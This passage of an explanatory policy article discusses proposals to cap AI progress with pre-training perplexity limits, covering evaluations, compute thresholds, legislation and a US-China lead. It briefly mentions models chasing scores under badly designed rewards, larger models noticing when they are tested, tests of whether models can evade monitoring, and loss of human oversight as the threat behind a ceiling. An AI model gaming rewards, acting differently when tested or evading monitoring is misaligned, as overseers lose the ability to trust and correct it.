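A ban on any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed somewhat less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, although larger models may be better at noticing when they are being tested.

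Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, external auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks progress in monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance figures.

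Computation, the older measure, has a similar problem. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold above which California's frontier AI law applies. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better guide than computation alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation.

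#### Whether a ceiling would hold

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that a limit on perplexity would be worth having but that other proposals are better. It points out that a company could cheat. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to every token containing a Z. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

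Larsen and colleagues also worry that research progress will build up unused while a ceiling is in place. Suppose research would normally raise a capability index by one point a month. If a ceiling keeps models at the same level for six months while research continues, a company that breaks the ceiling could gain most of the six points very quickly, and so could a rival that stole the research. They would therefore limit research on better pretraining methods as well. They still consider a temporary ceiling useful unless the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

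InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Anthropic's voluntary measures have the same problems of enforcement and verification. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

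Legislation could deal with some of this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law, that would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a general ceiling, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Chinese developers stay six to seven months behind American ones, they would pass today's American models long before then. Officials would also have to decide what counts as dangerous before blocking a model, which is the same judgement that a threat profile records.

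#### The threats behind a ceiling

OpenAI's proposal also assumes a particular threat, an AI system that people can no longer oversee. InfoCom reports that the conditions for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. A company worried mainly about terrorists would set different conditions, and might want a much lower limit for models that anyone can download. A limit set to prevent loss of control also does nothing about misuse of the models below it.

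Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. On this view, how long a ceiling can last also depends on an estimate of what a particular opponent can do.

According to ChinaTalk, the United States has more room for limits than many people assume. Chinese developers learn a lot by following American ones, and without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for longer, their rivals would have less to learn from, so the gap might barely shrink. Limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Qian doubts that better estimates would settle the matter. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead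 would be enough, and the policies on offer implied that a larger one is always better.
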